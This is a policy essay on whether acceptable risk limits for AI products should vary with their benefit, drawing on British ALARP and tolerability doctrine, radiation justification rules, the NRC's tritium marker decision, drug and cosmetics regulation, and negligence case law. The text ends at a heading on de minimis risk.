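# Should acceptable AI risk depend on how much the application is worth?

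## What do ALARP, de minimis and proportionality mean?

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm that a society lets an activity impose on people. Regulators of power stations, aircraft, chemical plants and medicines have worked for decades on how much to allow, because almost everything useful carries some danger and requiring perfect safety would amount to a ban. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates the problem because much the same technology can run a child's toy and a hospital's diagnostic service.

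Suppose one AI product is a soft toy that chats with small children, and another reads chest scans and flags early cancers. Analysts estimate that each will seriously harm about one in every 100,000 people who use it or depend on it in a year, the toy by giving a child dangerous advice and the scan reader by missing a tumour that a doctor would have caught. Families would lose an amusement if the toy left the market, whereas more cancers would go unnoticed overall if the scan reader did. Should both products meet the same risk limit, or should the toy meet a stricter one because it offers less benefit? A use-dependent limit is one that is looser or stricter depending on the benefit expected from the use. ALARP, de minimis risk and proportionality are three older doctrines that bear on whether such limits make sense.

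Risk here means the likelihood and severity of harm combined. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it this way and notes that some recent risk-management standards also include good effects. The narrower meaning is better here because we can't weigh a risk against a benefit that has already been subtracted from it. A risk threshold, or limit, is a level of estimated risk above which an activity may not go ahead, or may go ahead only with further measures. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place.

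### The British tolerability framework

Britain has an unusually explicit official account of how limits, costs and benefits fit together. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield's report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear plants. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. It then set out the approach for work hazards in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The framework is still in use. HSE describes the framework's principles as unaltered, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, treats tolerability as central to its own decisions. But HSE (2025) is reviewing its more detailed advice to inspectors, which dates from 2001.

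HSE distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of a benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it stands. HSE's framework sorts risks into three regions, with rough numerical boundaries for risks of death.

| Region | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What follows |
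|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, save for exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if its risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator would not usually press for more |

For scale, HSE put the yearly risk of death by lightning at 1 in 10 million, and the risk from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public. For major industrial sites, HSE also proposes to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE calls all these criteria guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries are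 far below them and public concern usually forces action first.

The regions rest on different moral ideas. In the top region, HSE applies an "equity-based" criterion, under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, whatever the gain to others. Lower down, it applies a "utility-based" criterion, comparing the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. HSE thought neither was adequate alone, because utility sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear, and equity tends to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, which leads to safety spending out of all proportion to the result.

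A benefit can override even the upper limit on risk in narrow cases. HSE, for example, allows a rescue crew to enter the intolerable region for a short time while saving lives.

### Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". It applies in the middle region, where an operator must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test.

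The Court of Appeal set out the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A mine owner must compare the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only by proving that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. The owner must also make this comparison before an accident happens, according to a further line of the judgment quoted in Bampton's (2025) conference slides on ALARP.

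In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. ALARP instead presumes that the measure should go ahead, and can require it even when it costs more than the harm it prevents. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees as grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people as clearly proportionate.

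For the cases in between, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views that circulated among pipeline operators, reduces the test to a ratio. Let C be the yearly cost of a measure, B the money value of the harm it would prevent in a year, and D the "disproportion factor". The operator may refuse the measure only if

C / B > D.

Putting a money value on B requires a value for each death avoided, and in 2001 HSE used about £1m. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If an average person would pay about £10 to cut their chance of death by one in 100,000, then 100,000 such people would together pay about £1m to prevent one expected death.

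The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how large D must be before the disproportion counts as gross. HSE has no formula either, but it does have rules of thumb. In its submission to the Sizewell B inquiry, it proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Its inspectors of hazardous installations worked from similar numbers. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives these as a factor of 1 or 2 for risks close to broadly acceptable and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable.

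So the required ratio rises with the risk. HSE gives little argument for this, but a rationale is easy to reconstruct. Above the upper limit cost hardly counts, so D is in effect infinite. Near the bottom of the scale it may not be worth spending anything. If D climbs gradually between those two points, an operator whose estimate falls just under the limit does not drop suddenly from an absolute duty to a light one. Uncertainty is another reason for D to rise with the risk. HSE warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Near the upper limit, an error of that size could mean that people are already living with an unacceptable risk, so a heavy bias towards safety is a sensible precaution.

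Most workplaces don't do this calculation. Inspectors compare the operator's precautions with recognised good practice, and HSE does not let a calculation undermine that practice. Explicit weighing is for complex hazards and for technologies too new to have settled practice.

### De minimis risk and proportionality

A de minimis risk is one that regulators treat as too small to need regulation or further reduction. The name comes from the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. If the risks from the talking toy and the scan reader were both de minimis, it wouldn't matter how much either product was worth, because neither risk would need to be justified by a benefit.

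The broadly acceptable region mostly determines where the regulator spends its effort. It resembles a de minimis floor, and HSE wrote in 1992 that risks at this level "need not claim attention", but it exempts nobody from the duty to reduce risk. By 2001 HSE had taken the stricter position that operators must still take any reasonably practicable measure, however low the risk. A cheap fix for a one-in-ten-million danger is therefore compulsory in principle. Whether a true exemption would be defensible, given that many tiny risks can add up, is a separate dispute.

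Proportionality is a test that courts apply to acts of the state, especially in European Union law and human rights law. A measure that restricts people must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it can advance that aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. Its burdens must also not outweigh the benefits of achieving the aim. A ban on talking toys would have a legitimate aim, the safety of children, and would probably be suitable. It might fail on necessity if a content filter protected children equally well. If the ban passed these tests, a court would weigh what makers and families lose against the harm it prevents.

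The product's worth does count in that last step, because a restriction would sacrifice some of it, and a ban on the scan reader would be much harder to defend than a ban on the toy. But proportionality is only a test of a limit that someone else has chosen, and several different limits could pass it. HSE uses "proportionate" often and more loosely, usually to mean only that effort should match the size of the risk.

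### Where an activity's worth can enter

An activity's worth can affect its regulation in three ways. First, it can determine whether the activity is allowed at all. In radiation protection, for example, a rule called justification permits a practice only if its benefit outweighs the harm it may cause. Second, worth can determine how high the risk limit is. A regulator might allow a diagnostic service a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 but allow a novelty only 1 in a million. Third, worth can affect how much the operator must spend on safety once the activity is under the limit. Strictly speaking, the limit is use-dependent only in the second case.

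ALARP applies to spending on safety. It compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm the measure would prevent, and doesn't count the worth of the activity. Suppose a safeguard for the talking toy would cost £2m a year and prevent £0.5m of harm, so the ratio C / B is 4. If the risk is high enough for a disproportion factor of 10, the maker must install the safeguard, because 4 is less than 10. If the risk is lower and the factor is 3, the maker may refuse. With the same numbers, the answers would be the same for the scan reader, even though it finds cancers and the toy tells bedtime stories, because the factor depends on the size of the risk and not on the product's purpose.

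HSE's own wording is less clear-cut than this. In 1992 it described the duty in the middle region as reducing risk to the lowest practicable level "bearing in mind the benefits flowing from its acceptance", before mentioning the cost of further reduction. Benefits explain why a society tolerates any risk in that region, but HSE does not grade them. Its 2001 list of the benefits for which people generally tolerate risk includes personal convenience alongside jobs, electricity and the water supply. An entertaining toy could therefore enter the tolerable region on the same terms as a power station, and its maker would then have to weigh the cost of further risk reduction in the same way.

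### When the only measure is withdrawal

The result changes if the only effective measure is to withdraw the product from the market. The sacrifice is then the product's whole net value to its users and supplier, after subtracting the costs of providing it but before subtracting any harm. Suppose this value is £1m a year for a novelty app and £500m a year for a medical service. Suppose also that each causes £0.5m of harm a year, that withdrawal would prevent all of it, and that nothing more dangerous would replace the product.

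| | Novelty app | Medical service |
|---|---|---|
| Net value lost by withdrawal (C) | £1m | £500m |
| Harm prevented (B) | £0.5m | £0.5m |
| Ratio C / B | 2 | 1,000 |
| Outcome at a factor of 3 | Withdraw | Stay |
| Outcome at a factor of 10 | Withdraw | Stay |
| Harm at which withdrawal becomes compulsory, factor of 10 | £0.1m | £50m |

The last row follows from rearranging the test. A product may stay only while its yearly harm is below C / D, so the harm it may cause rises in direct proportion to its value. This is in effect a use-dependent limit, but the ceiling on individual risk would still apply. A £500m service that exposed people to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 would therefore remain unacceptable.

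Much therefore depends on whether giving up the activity counts as a measure. HSE does not appear to have ruled on this directly, but indirect evidence suggests that an operator need not include its own closure among the measures it considers. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE tells its staff they have to accept that some harm will occur even when a risk is ALARP, because no one can eliminate a risk entirely "unless the activity is stopped". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, covered chemical sites and other major accident hazards. In it, HSE had operators list everything more they could do, and said that only in a minority of cases would there be nothing left short of shutting the plant down completely. HSE therefore did not treat closure as one of the measures to be listed.

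The British rules on hazardous substances provide some evidence on the other side. An employer must first try to prevent exposure, for instance by avoiding the substance, and may rely on ventilation or protective equipment only where prevention is not reasonably practicable. Giving something up counts as a safety measure here. But an employer who stops using a solvent can usually make the same product with another one, so the rules offer little evidence on whether abandoning the product itself would also count.

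Regulators make most decisions about bans. HSE considers a ban when no control would work reliably, when public concern will not subside, or when the benefits cannot justify the risks. Such bans are rare, but they cover 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain, and certain lead glazes in pottery. HSE based both bans partly on the availability of good alternatives. A business can also close because it cannot meet a mandatory minimum standard, and HSE accepted in 1992 that this could happen, but no one weighs the worth of the business in that case. On this evidence, ALARP as HSE practises it is not a use-dependent limit. It would become one only if someone with the authority to order withdrawal considered it as an option.

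The operator probably should not make this judgement, because it would count only its own losses. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE limits the costs of a measure to those that duty-holders unavoidably incur. Under that rule, losing a profitable toy would count as a large cost and losing a diagnostic service that ran at a loss would count as almost none, which is close to the reverse of what a use-dependent limit is meant to achieve. When HSE itself considers a ban, it can count wider costs, including lost convenience and reduced choice for consumers.

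The line between a safeguard and a withdrawal is also blurred in practice. Slides from UKOPA (2006) count business losses from any plant shutdown among the costs of a measure, and HSE counts productivity losses that result directly from the measure. Both therefore include some of the activity's worth in the sacrifice. The same can happen with AI products. If the scan reader's maker makes it decline every doubtful image, it will miss some of the diagnoses that made it valuable. If the toy's maker blocks doubtful questions, the toy will be duller. ALARP can therefore treat the two products differently, to the extent that a safeguard reduces their value.

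### Setting a limit and applying it

HSE says some risks are unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", which seems to leave no room for use-dependent limits near the top of the scale. Koessler and colleagues, who write mainly about how AI developers should use risk thresholds, think the statement applies only when someone uses a limit to judge an activity. They argue that benefits should always count when someone defines the limit, and that greater benefits can justify a higher threshold. They treat the cost of reducing risk as a separate trade-off, which separates the ALARP question from the question of what an activity is worth.

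HSE's figures fit this reading fairly well. The public limit of 1 in 10,000 is for people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", so it already includes a judgement about benefit. HSE also wrote in 1992 that it did not apply precisely the same limits to every industry, and in 2001 that what people find tolerable may differ between peace and war. A regulator could therefore set one limit for toys and a looser one for diagnostic systems, then refuse to consider any maker's arguments about the benefits of its particular product. Makers would then have a reason to dispute which category their product belongs in, for example by selling a talking toy as a speech therapy aid.

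## Do existing safety rules accept more risk from more useful products?

Several safety rules accept more risk from more useful products, and a few quantify the difference. Most are based on the usefulness of a whole category, such as smoke detectors or cosmetics, rather than that of one maker's product. Radiation protection is the clearest precedent because its regulators explicitly consider the purpose of an exposure.

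### Justification in radiation protection

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose recommendations underlie most national radiation law, uses three principles. Under the first, justification, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". The second, optimisation, means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), given economic and social factors, and closely resembles ALARP. The third, dose limits, caps the total that any one person may receive from regulated sources. A practice must be justified before anyone considers how far to reduce its doses, so a pointless use of radiation should be rejected even if its doses are tiny.

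The ICRP's justification test requires only that a practice have a positive net benefit, because the ICRP thinks that finding the best of all the alternatives is beyond the job of a radiation authority. The test still permits more harm from a more valuable practice, as long as nobody's dose exceeds the limit. Considering withdrawal under ALARP would give the same trade-off between harm and benefit if the disproportion factor were 1, meaning that the benefit lost by withdrawing a product counted equally against the harm avoided.

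Someone then has to judge the benefit. In a draft safety guide, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expected regulators to be competent at assessing harm from radiation but not at determining benefit. US officials sent the draft to the states for comment in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Opportunity to Review and Comment on International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Draft* (2012). The IAEA worried that a regulator's decisions would reflect the personal views of whoever made them, so it recommended consultation on a scale that matched the importance of the practice. It also narrowed what regulators had to assess. For smoke detectors, a regulator should weigh the radiation against the value of detecting fires, but need not consider the detector's cost.

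### The American limits for consumer products

Some household products contain a little radioactive material, such as the americium in many smoke detectors, and Americans need no licence to own them. The policy on granting this exemption goes back to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Use of Byproduct Material and Source Material* (1965), which based approval on both the radiation exposure and "the apparent usefulness of the product". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the older agency's regulatory work, issued the current version, *Consumer Product Policy Statement* (2014). It sets no single acceptable dose for all products and allows more beneficial ones to expose people to a somewhat larger fraction of the public dose limit than products of limited benefit.

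The NRC gave two classes of product as examples. Self-luminous products glow without a battery and can serve many purposes. Gas and aerosol detectors, including smoke detectors, must be intended to protect health, safety or property.

| | Yearly dose in routine use | Rough risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Luminous toys, adornments and frivolous products | Not eligible for the exemption | – |
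| Other self-luminous products | 1 millirem | 1 in 2 million |
| Gas and aerosol detectors | 5 millirem | 1 in 400,000 |
| Public dose limit | 100 millirem | 1 in 20,000 |

For scale, the average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The risk column uses the ICRP's rule of thumb of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per 100,000 millirem, which is very uncertain at doses this low.

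The NRC allows a smoke detector to expose its owner to five times as much radiation as a luminous gadget, and its stated reason is that the detector does more good. This is a use-dependent limit in the strict sense, but it applies only to very low doses, at most a few hundredths of the limit for the public. On HSE's scale, the gadget would be in the broadly acceptable region and the detector slightly above it. However useful the product, the chance of anyone receiving a dose large enough to cause injuries such as radiation burns must be negligible, even in a severe accident.

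The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not allow luminous toys, however low the radiation dose. It normally presumes that a product has some use and doesn't investigate how useful it is. It makes an exception where the benefit is doubtful and the product could spread widely, and it names toys, novelties and adornments as uses that "may be of marginal benefit". For off-the-shelf goods that children might mishandle, it expects "an unusual degree of utility and safety".

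The NRC had practical reasons for being this strict about household goods. These products can expose almost the entire population to radiation. One person may own many of them, and once they are on sale the NRC cannot control or even find out how many. It also thought that unjustified products were most likely to appear in the consumer market, and that a mistaken approval would be hardest to reverse there.

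The policy is not entirely consistent. The NRC still approves uranium as a colouring for decorative glass, a use older than the atomic energy programme. A glass bowl does no more good than a luminous toy, so the NRC seems to have given more weight to the history of this use than to its benefit.

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to replace ALARA in its rules with set actions at set dose levels, while leaving the dose limits alone, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). The ASNT, a society for non-destructive testing, lists ten parts of the federal code that the proposal would amend. The list doesn't include Parts 30 and 32, which contain the exemptions for luminous products and detectors. A separate proposal, *Modernizing NRC Regulations for Byproduct Material Use* (2026), matters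 more here. It would end the annual reports that distributors of exempt products have to file, according to Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes NRC Proposes Overhaul of Byproduct Materials Regulations* (2026). The NRC has relied on industry reporting to check that many small doses are not adding up to a large one.

### The tritium marker

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that can make a coating glow for years. A company called CampCo wanted to sell small tritium markers to the American public, and its petition is a good test of the policy because the product was a borderline case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Distribution of Tritium Markers* (2015) sets out both sides. CampCo said in its December 2011 petition that the markers would help soldiers recover lost items, rescue workers locate tagged equipment at night, hunters find their gear and campers their tents. It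 later supplied a dose assessment to show that exposures would be acceptably low.

CampCo also objected to the rules themselves. The NRC may refuse a licence to distribute a luminous product if it cannot reasonably foresee how people will use the product. CampCo called this test subjective and thought it unfair to reject applicants on grounds for which the regulations gave no criteria. It made the same complaint about the term "frivolous use", which the NRC had never clearly defined, and cited President Obama's 2009 memorandum on scientific integrity in support. It also argued that a marker should not be banned outright just because someone might misuse it as a toy.

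The company asked for three changes:

- a guarantee that an applicant who met the written safety criteria could not be refused a licence
- a statement that markers for labelling equipment are not toys or adornments, and that nobody may sell them as such
- a specific exemption for markers containing up to 25 millicuries of tritium, a measure of how radioactive they are.

The NRC turned down all three in July 2015, mainly on the grounds that nobody can assess a product's likely doses, accidents, misuse and benefits without knowing what it is for. It did not base its refusal on the dose. The marker was 1.8 cm long and nothing in its design tied it to a particular job, so people might hang it on a zip or wear it as jewellery. The NRC judged that the potential for such uses outweighed the useful ones.

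Children were another concern, because a small glowing object would appeal to them and they could easily get one. The marker therefore had to have unusual utility, which it lacked because other products served most of the same purposes. Battery-powered lights, for example, could mark a tent. A tritium marker never needs to be switched on, but 25 millicuries gives only a little light, and tritium lights built into products with a clear purpose already offered some of the same benefit.

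The NRC answered the point about missing definitions by saying that its staff could apply the ordinary dictionary meanings of "toy" and "adornment" case by case. It had given the same answer in 2014 to someone who asked it to define "useful" and "frivolous" and offered suggestions.

CampCo had reason to object to the word "frivolous". A manufacturer can't tell from a dictionary whether finding a tent in the dark is frivolous, and if it can't predict the NRC's answer, it may spend years on a product that it will never sell. But the NRC's decision depended less on that word than the petition implied. It also depended on unforeseeable uses, appeal to children and the availability of substitutes, all of which a company can check before it applies. And companies could easily have designed around a precise definition, as CampCo showed by proposing to state that its markers were not toys.

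The same problem arises with a general-purpose AI model, which can have many uses its developer does not know about at release. Nobody can add up the benefits of unknown uses, some of which will be frivolous and some of which will attract children. On the NRC's reasoning, a developer could not claim a looser limit for the whole model by pointing to cancer diagnosis, just as CampCo could not by pointing to rescue workers. The NRC was willing to approve tritium in products with a specific use, such as watch dials and marine compasses. The equivalent for AI would be to set limits for finished products, such as software that reads medical scans, rather than for the model inside them.

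General-purpose AI models differ from the tritium marker in important ways. Much of a model's value comes from its many possible uses, which were a drawback in the marker. The NRC also loses control of a marker once it is sold, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for harmful uses and block some of them. A model that anyone can download and run privately is closer to the marker. Finally, the NRC refused only to let unlicensed members of the public have the markers, so the equivalent for AI would be restricting access to a model, not banning it.

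### British decisions by class

In Britain, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* bar anyone from starting a new class or type of practice involving radiation until the government has found it justified. Ministers originally had to ask whether the practice's economic, social or other benefits justified it "in relation to" the harm to health. *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation (Amendment) Regulations 2018* made the test clearer by requiring ministers to ask whether the benefit to individuals or society "outweighs" that harm.

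The UK Government's guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), describes how this works. The uses within a class should have broadly similar benefits and harms. Industrial radiography can therefore form a single class, while nuclear power may need separate decisions for reactor designs that differ substantially. An applicant has to appraise the benefits and harms of the practice, including economic effects and waste disposal. According to the guidance, comparing the two is "likely to be subjective" in most cases. After a favourable decision, the practice must still keep doses within the limits and as low as reasonably practicable.

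Britain follows the ICRP's modest version of the test, so applicants don't have to compare their practice with other ways of getting the same benefit. The NRC was more demanding when it counted the availability of battery-powered lights against CampCo. But Britain can now review an existing practice if there is important new evidence about another technique with the same purpose.

The two countries also reached different results on much the same product. The 2023 edition of the guidance lists the use of tritium lights in "sighting and location markers" among the practices that existed before February 2018. A marker like CampCo's would therefore probably need no new justification decision in Britain, although other radiation controls would apply. The NRC had accepted that countries would differ in such judgements. If they differ over a tritium marker, they seem likely to disagree more widely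 about the worth of an AI companion or an image generator.

Since 2018, the decision-maker has had to be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice. For example, if one secretary of state is promoting a reactor design, a different one has to decide whether it is justified. A government that wanted to judge AI uses this way would need a decision-maker with no stake in the industry's growth.

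Ministers cannot weigh benefits against risks for toys and personal ornaments, because Regulation 20 of the *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* forbids anyone to knowingly or recklessly add any amount of a radioactive substance to them. The ban on imports and exports also covers cosmetics. The UK Government defines a toy as anything designed or intended for play by children under 14, and says the rule on ornaments is meant for things people wear in which the radioactivity is purely decorative. On that reading, adding tritium to a pendant is unlawful even though a watch can lawfully have the same tritium in its hands.

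### Medicines and cosmetics

Medicines regulators accept much more serious harms from drugs with larger benefits. In the European Union and the United States, a drug's benefits must outweigh its risks for the condition it is meant to treat. Serious liver damage would keep a headache pill off the market, but regulators may accept the same side effect in a drug that prolongs the lives of people with cancer.

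Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug sold as Tysabri, shows that regulators will accept even a risk of death from a sufficiently useful product. In a two-year trial, patients taking it had about two-thirds fewer relapses than those given a placebo, and a 42% lower risk of a lasting increase in disability. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers suspended sales because patients in trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. Yousry and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. The FDA nevertheless let the drug return in June 2006, under a programme that registers and monitors every patient.

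The risk varied more than a hundredfold between groups of patients. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, estimated it at less than 1 in 10,000 for people without antibodies to the virus that causes PML. It was about 11 in 1,000 for people who had the antibodies, had previously taken immunosuppressants and had been on the drug for more than two years. Roughly a fifth of the patients who developed PML had died. For the highest-risk group, that suggests a yearly risk of death of very roughly 1 in 1,000, ten times the level that HSE treats as unacceptable for members of the public.

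European regulators also judged this drug differently for different uses. They authorised it for multiple sclerosis in 2006 but refused it in 2007 for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. They thought its benefit for Crohn's was too small and too poorly shown to outweigh risks that included PML. The FDA approved it for Crohn's in 2008, for patients whom other treatments had failed. Regulators can therefore set different limits for different uses of one product, at least where a doctor controls who receives it, but two competent regulators can still disagree about whether the benefit of a use outweighs its risks.

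Medicine is a weaker precedent for AI than it appears from these figures, because the patient who risks PML also hopes to avoid a relapse, and can refuse the treatment. The ICRP recognises that patients are in a different position and does not apply its dose limits to their medical exposure. For consumer products, the NRC accepts benefits that go to society as a whole rather than to the people exposed, but it gives the low doses as its reason. These rules suggest that a large benefit can justify a large risk mainly when the same person gets both. An AI system that reads patients' scans nearly meets that condition, but one that benefits its users and endangers strangers does not, however useful it is.

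EU cosmetics law does not allow a product's benefits to offset its health risks. Article 3 of the 2009 Cosmetics Regulation requires a cosmetic to be safe for human health under normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The legislators explained in the preamble that "a risk-benefit reasoning should not justify a risk to human health". The maker of a face cream therefore can't excuse even a small number of injuries by arguing that the cream makes millions of people happier.

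A product can count as "safe" and still carry some risk. The EU's scientific advisers usually look for the highest dose that causes no harm in tests to be at least 100 times the dose that people absorb. Some hair dyes contain well-known allergens and stay on the market with concentration limits and printed warnings. If regulators removed every product that gave somebody a rash, few hair dyes would be left, so experts probably make some allowance for what people want when they decide what counts as safe. But a manufacturer cannot argue for a looser standard by claiming that its own product is especially valuable.

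### Devices with no medical purpose

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 uses both approaches. It covers ordinary medical devices and also six groups of products, listed in Annex XVI, that work like medical devices but have no medical purpose. They include non-corrective contact lenses, skin fillers, fat-removal equipment, hair-removal lasers, and devices that stimulate the brain through the skull.

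For a medical device, sections 1 and 8 of Annex I require the risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Section 9 removes this comparison for the products in Annex XVI, which must instead present no risk at all, or no more than "the maximum acceptable risk related to the product's use" that is consistent with a high level of protection for health and safety. Similarly, manufacturers of these products who would otherwise have to demonstrate a clinical benefit need only show that the product performs as intended.

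A contact lens that corrects short sight and one that only turns brown eyes blue can be made of the same material, and either can cause an eye infection. The maker of the corrective lens may argue that some risk of infection is acceptable because the lens helps the wearer see, but the maker of the coloured lens can't make that argument. A lens that does both has to meet both sets of requirements, so a maker can't avoid the stricter set by adding a medical function.

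It is hard to say how much stricter the rule is in practice. Section 9 gives no figure for the maximum acceptable risk, and the phrase "related to the product's use" leaves room for an assessor to consider what the product is for. Still, the drafters chose not to weigh benefits to appearance or entertainment against a product's risk. Legislators could make the same choice for a talking toy. The rule for mixed purposes would then leave the toy's maker little to gain from relabelling it as a speech therapy aid.

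### Worthwhile risks in negligence law

Courts face a related question after an injury. In a negligence claim, the judge asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and in English law the answer can depend on what the defendant was trying to achieve.

In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firefighters were called to free a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle a few hundred yards from their station. They needed a large jack, but the vehicle designed to carry it was out on another job, so they put it on an ordinary lorry with nothing to hold it in place. When the driver braked, the jack slid and injured a fireman named Watt. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim against his employer.

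Lord Justice Denning began from the rule that a court must balance a risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, which is the comparison behind ALARP. He then added that "you must balance the risk against the end to be achieved". Watt would have won, he said, if a business had done the same thing for profit, with no emergency. But he agreed that fire engines and ambulances should not drive through red lights, because the danger was too great even when the purpose was to save life.

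Less serious purposes can also justify some risk. In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), an 18-year-old broke his neck diving into shallow water at a lake in a public park. The council had put up signs forbidding swimming and planned to cover the beaches with soil and plants to keep people out of the water, but had not yet done so. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the council was not liable. Lord Hoffmann said that what counts as reasonable depends on the likelihood and seriousness of injury, the cost of prevention, and the social value of the activity that creates the risk.

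Most visitors came to sunbathe, paddle and play with their children, and did so safely. Planting over the beaches would have taken that away from all of them to protect a few people who ignored the signs. Lord Hoffmann also thought that adults should be free to take obvious risks with their own safety. The judges gave real weight to an ordinary day out, which is a challenge for anyone who assumes that entertainment has almost no value. But the maker of a toy that gives dangerous advice to a five-year-old could not rely on the argument from free choice.

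Parliament then put part of this reasoning into the Compensation Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales. Under section 1, a court deciding whether someone should have taken a precaution may consider whether requiring it could prevent or discourage "a desirable activity". The Act doesn't define the phrase, so judges decide which activities are desirable. The government meant the section to reflect the existing law, not to lower the standard of care.

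A later case narrowed what a defendant can count as a benefit. In *Scout Association v Barnes* (2010), a 13-year-old scout hurt his shoulder in a game that involved running around a hall with the main lights off. Nobody doubted the value of scouting, but a majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence because the darkness had made the game more dangerous and added only excitement. The majority weighed the extra risk of playing in the dark against the extra benefit of doing so. Applied to AI, this reasoning would stop the maker of a good educational app from using the app's overall value to defend one risky feature, such as a chatbot that encourages children to keep secrets.

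In these cases, a judge looks at one accident after the facts are known and may give "social value" whatever weight seems right, rather than setting limits in advance. Still, English judges have considered an activity's worth without a formula, and they have refused to let it excuse every risk.

### Products with almost no use

American product liability law contains a rule that comes close to banning very dangerous products that have little use. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. Under its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), someone who claims that a product's design is defective normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A commentary on this rule describes an exception that several courts had suggested. Makers could be liable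 for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, one that is highly dangerous and has very little social utility, even if no safer design exists.

The institute's main example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to hurt a child. Usually the injured child would have an easy case, because the company could have made a gun that fires water or table-tennis balls. But suppose the company replies that buyers want realism and that only hard pellets are realistic. If the court accepts this description of the product, no alternative design remains, because the feature buyers value also causes the injury. The court could still hold the company liable by deciding that a capacity to injure is unacceptable in a children's toy.

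The other example is a prank cigar that explodes and sets fire to a man's beard. No design can keep the prank without the explosion. The institute thought a jury could still find the cigar defective, on the ground that nobody should have sold it at all.

Courts have hardly ever held a manufacturer liable on this basis, and the institute only described what might follow if a court recognised the exception. Some similar earlier decisions did not last. In *O'Brien v Muskin* (1983), for example, the New Jersey Supreme Court let a jury consider whether an above-ground swimming pool was too dangerous for its usefulness, even without proof of a safer design. The state legislature cut this back in 1987. A claimant in New Jersey must now show by clear and convincing evidence that a product is egregiously unsafe, that it has little or no usefulness, and that its danger is either hidden from ordinary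 users or extends to other people.

Judges have been reluctant to call products manifestly unreasonable, partly because they think banning a whole category of goods is a job for legislatures and regulators. They have also been unwilling to call popular products useless. In *Parish v Jumpking* (2006), a man paralysed in a trampoline accident asked the Iowa Supreme Court to treat trampolines as manifestly unreasonable. The court refused, citing their wide use and their value as exercise. A talking toy with many happy customers would probably escape the rule for the same reason.

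## Can a risk be small enough to ignore whatever the use is worth?

If some risks were too small to need any justification, regulators would not need to decide what the products that carry them are worth. A talking toy and an AI system that reads medical scans could go on sale on the same terms, as long as the risks of both fell below this de minimis level. American agencies have used such levels for decades, with mixed results in court and little support from philosophers.

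### Why ignore small risks?

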